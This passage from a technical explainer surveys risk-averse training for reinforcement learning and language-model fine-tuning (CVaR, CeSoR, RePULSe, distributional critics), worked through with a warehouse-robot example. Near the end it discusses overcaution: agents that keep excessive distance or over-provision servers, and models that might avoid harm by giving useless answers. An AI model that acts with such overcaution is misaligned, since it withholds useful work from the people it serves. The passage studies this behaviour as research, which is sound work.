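| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

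The GPT-4 evaluation is better evidence than the cost model evaluation, because Peng and colleagues also used the cost model in training. The two evaluations used largely different prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

RePO's penalty still weights harm by its frequency. One answer in 10,000 with a cost of 1,000 adds as much to the average as one answer in ten with a cost of 1.

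### Training on the worst episodes

Maximising CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, gives rare disasters more weight by ignoring the other outcomes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method:

1. Run a batch of $N$ episodes and add up the rewards in each to get its return, $R$.
2. Estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of the returns, $\hat q$.
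3. Discard every episode with a return above $\hat q$.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight $(R - \hat q)/(\alpha N)$ and update the policy, using this weight in place of the usual advantage.

No weight is ever positive, so the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely.

In the warehouse robot's 10,000 fast episodes, the 1% quantile is +1, so the deliveries get a weight of zero and each collision gets −1,001/100, or about −10. Ordinary training divides each advantage by 10,000, so a collision would get about −0.1.

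Clipping the rewards first can remove all of this signal. Suppose the robot also drops 490 parcels, at −1 each. With raw rewards, the worst 100 episodes are the ten collisions and 90 of the dropped parcels. The quantile is −1, so each collision still has a weight of about −10. After clipping to [−1, 1], all 500 failures have a return of −1, equal to the quantile, so every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch.

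Greenberg and colleagues use the term "tail barrier" for a block of identical returns at the bottom of the distribution. They show that the gradient vanishes if the block makes up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. Clipping can easily create such a block, though they did not study clipping.

### Too few disasters in a batch

Training batches usually contain far fewer than 10,000 episodes. In a batch of 256, the worst 1% is two or three episodes. The chance that the batch includes at least one collision is $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. In the other 77% of batches, the worst episodes are ordinary deliveries (if no parcels were dropped), and the policy does not change.

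Discarding the better episodes can also keep the policy from learning what to do instead. Greenberg and colleagues show this with a maze in which the shortest route passes a guard post. In 20% of episodes a guard is present, and an agent that takes this route loses an average of 32 points to the guard. The short route has the higher average return, but a longer route has the better CVaR at 5%.

During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded them all. In most training steps, the worst episodes were ones where the agent wandered until time ran out. These all had the same return, −32, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

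The CeSoR algorithm makes two changes. It starts with $\alpha = 1$, which uses every episode, and lowers $\alpha$ to the target over the first 80% of training. It also learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes and simulates them more often, then gives those episodes less weight to correct for the oversampling. The agent learned to take the long route only when both changes were used.

Suppose the warehouse robot's collisions all happen when someone steps into its path. Someone does so in 1% of simulated episodes, and the robot hits them one time in ten. If engineers make someone step out in half of the episodes, a batch of 256 will contain about 13 collisions. Each of these episodes then needs a weight of 1/50 to keep the estimates correct.

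Greenberg and colleagues clipped such weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. Here, the same limits would give each collision ten times its proper weight and make the robot more cautious than intended. The method also requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier to get in a simulator than in a real warehouse.

### Language models trained on their worst replies

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the gradual schedule to RLHF. Their method starts with full batches and slowly reduces the number of replies used for each update, until PPO trains only on those with the lowest returns. They tested it on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with the tasks of continuing a film review positively and continuing a text without toxicity.

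On the most negative prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. On the most toxic prompts, risk-averse training raised the score for avoiding toxicity above that of ordinary RLHF, from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly on the film reviews, from 44.3 to 47.4.

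These experiments give little evidence about rare disasters. In the settings the researchers compared, the worst replies made up 20–40% of each batch, and the evaluation measured performance on difficult prompts, not rare failures on ordinary ones. Strange behaviour can also score well. One unfinished review described the film as awful and the plot as stupid, and ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued it with "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier gave this continuation a high score, although it contradicts the review.

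Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, published in September, train one model that accepts the risk level as an input. A developer could choose a small $\alpha$ for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. Instead of sorting the replies, they use another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

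The best threshold $\eta$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. For the robot without dropped parcels, $\eta = 1$ gives $1 - (0.001 \times 1{,}001)/0.01 = -99.1$, the same CVaR as before. A small network learns the threshold for each prompt and risk level, raising it if too few replies fall below the threshold and lowering it if too many do.

With Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the single policy performed almost as well as separate policies trained for each risk level. It added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to training time. However, the objective averages CVaR over prompts, so good results on most prompts can still offset terrible tail outcomes on one.

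### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, March 2026) proposes comparing the full distribution of a model's costs with a reference model's. The idea comes from stochastic dominance, by which one model is safer than another if it is no more likely to exceed any given level of cost. One can check this by sorting each model's costs and comparing the two lists rank by rank.

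Full dominance is hard to enforce, so the training method requires a minimum total improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, and $w(q)$ is the weight given to that quantile. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a limit related to CVaR.

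The formula has a serious weakness because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for 99% of answers and 5 for the rest, while the new model's are −11 for 99% and 1,000 for the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10.89, so the new model passes with $\kappa = 10$, the value the researchers used. Its average cost is −0.89, so it would fail the corresponding limit of −10 on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and say that in practice these typically approach zero by the end of training.

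They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several choices of weights, using three random seeds for each. According to the cost model, 55% of answers were safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version also reduced the highest costs more than Safe RLHF did, but it lowered the average cost about 8% less, and its answers were less helpful according to the reward model. With equal weights, 92% of answers were safe, so the dominance constraint alone did not clearly improve on limiting the average cost.

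The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That gap is smaller than the variation between seeds. A version with weights that rose exponentially towards the highest costs did better, with answers judged less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

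### Sampling failures on purpose

Ordinary training directly reduces the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes that reply. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad replies, so the remaining ones get fewer updates. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, October 2025) addresses this by training a second model to write the main model's likely failures. The method, RePULSe, is a training counterpart to the importance sampling that evaluators use to measure rare harm.

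The second model learns to imitate the distribution

$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the main model's probability of writing reply $y$ and $r(y)$ is the reward. This favours replies that are both bad and reasonably likely. The algorithm then lowers their probability under the main model, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own replies.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, a disastrous reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of −10, and every other reply has a reward of 1. The disastrous reply makes up about 86% of $\sigma$. Clipping the rewards to [−1, 1] first reduces its share to 0.07%, so training does little to make the second model write it.

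The researchers first tested RePULSe on a single prompt with replies of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad reply. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

The researchers then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe, which uses two sets of samples per update, made half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad replies, particularly where that rate was already low. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although they tested only ten prompts.

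RePULSe did less well when the main model still had much to learn, because ordinary methods benefited from their extra updates. If the main model already fails very rarely, the second model might have too few examples to learn from. Both the search for failures and the evaluation relied on the reward model, so neither would reveal a kind of harm that the reward model rates highly. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a capable second model would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it, since its purpose is to write bad replies.

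### Predicting the whole spread of returns

A critic normally predicts the average return, but in distributional reinforcement learning it predicts the distribution of returns, often as a set of quantiles. To learn the 5% quantile, for example, the algorithm raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step when a return is above it and lowers it by 0.95 of a step when a return is below it. The estimate settles where 5% of returns fall below it. Averaging the lowest quantiles gives an approximate CVaR for each action.

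The quantiles have to reach far enough into the tail to include the rare outcome. If the robot's critic predicts 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is the 0.5% quantile. Collisions happen in only 0.1% of episodes, so all 100 predictions are +1 and the risky policy looks perfect. With 2,000 quantiles, the lowest two are −1,000, and the average of all 2,000 is the correct −0.001.

If the engineers clip the rewards first, the critic learns the spread of the clipped rewards. It can still predict how often the robot fails, but collisions and dropped parcels both count as −1, and choosing a smaller $\alpha$ afterwards cannot separate them. Some distributional critics assign probabilities to a fixed grid of returns, which has a similar effect on any return beyond the end of the grid. Engineers can avoid this by making the grid wide enough or by rescaling the targets as Pop-Art does, which keeps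 their relative size.

Distributional methods do not remove the other difficulties of training on the tail. Greenberg and colleagues found that these methods have limitations similar to those of the standard CVaR method.

### Errors in the harm scores

An objective that gives more weight to the worst scores also gives more weight to the worst scoring errors. The DORO experiments showed this for wrong labels. Dai and colleagues' evaluation cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe, but their annotators agreed with each other about safety only 67% of the time.

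If 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and the cost model wrongly gives 90 harmless ones equally bad scores, errors make up 90% of the worst 1%. At two minutes per answer, people could check all 100 in less than three and a half hours. They could then correct the scores before training, which is safer than deleting the extremes. This check would miss dangerous answers that the cost model rates as safe, because they would fall outside the worst 1%. Developers have to look for those errors elsewhere, as Dai and colleagues did by collecting new prompts and human labels in later rounds.

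### Average performance and overcaution

Training on the tail sometimes lowers average performance too. Liu and colleagues compared policies that used Chaudhary and colleagues' method at different risk levels. The table shows the average score over the worst 20% and worst 80% of replies. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Replies used in training | Score on worst 20% | Score on worst 80% |
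|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail in all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, where the drop of 0.10 was smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.25). The results are encouraging, but the scores measure only the quality being trained, so they would not show whether the model avoided harm by giving useless answers.

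Some overcaution comes from poor training. Greenberg and colleagues tested agents in a driving game where the car ahead occasionally brakes hard. The standard CVaR agent kept an excessive distance, yet it scored lower on the worst 1% of episodes than an agent trained for the average. CeSoR kept a moderate distance, avoided the rare accidents, and improved the score on the worst 1% by 28%. In a server-allocation task, the standard CVaR agent ran eight servers at all times, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand rose.

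Overcaution can also come from the objective itself. If the warehouse robot's penalty for a collision were 100 points instead of 1,000, driving fast would earn an average of 0.899 points per episode, compared with 0.5 for driving slowly. Driving slowly would still have the better CVaR at 1%, at 0.5 compared with −9.1. If the 100 points already measure the full harm of a collision, the average is the better guide, and CVaR gives the harm too much weight. CVaR makes more sense if the penalty understates the harm, or if a single disaster would be intolerable however many deliveries succeed.

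Developers can compromise by maximising the average plus a small multiple of CVaR. In this example, driving fast would remain the better policy if the multiple were below about 0.04. Developers also have to choose $\alpha$, and Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted way to do so. Work on energy systems often uses values between 10% and 1%, but even the worst 1% of the robot's episodes contains nine ordinary deliveries for every collision.
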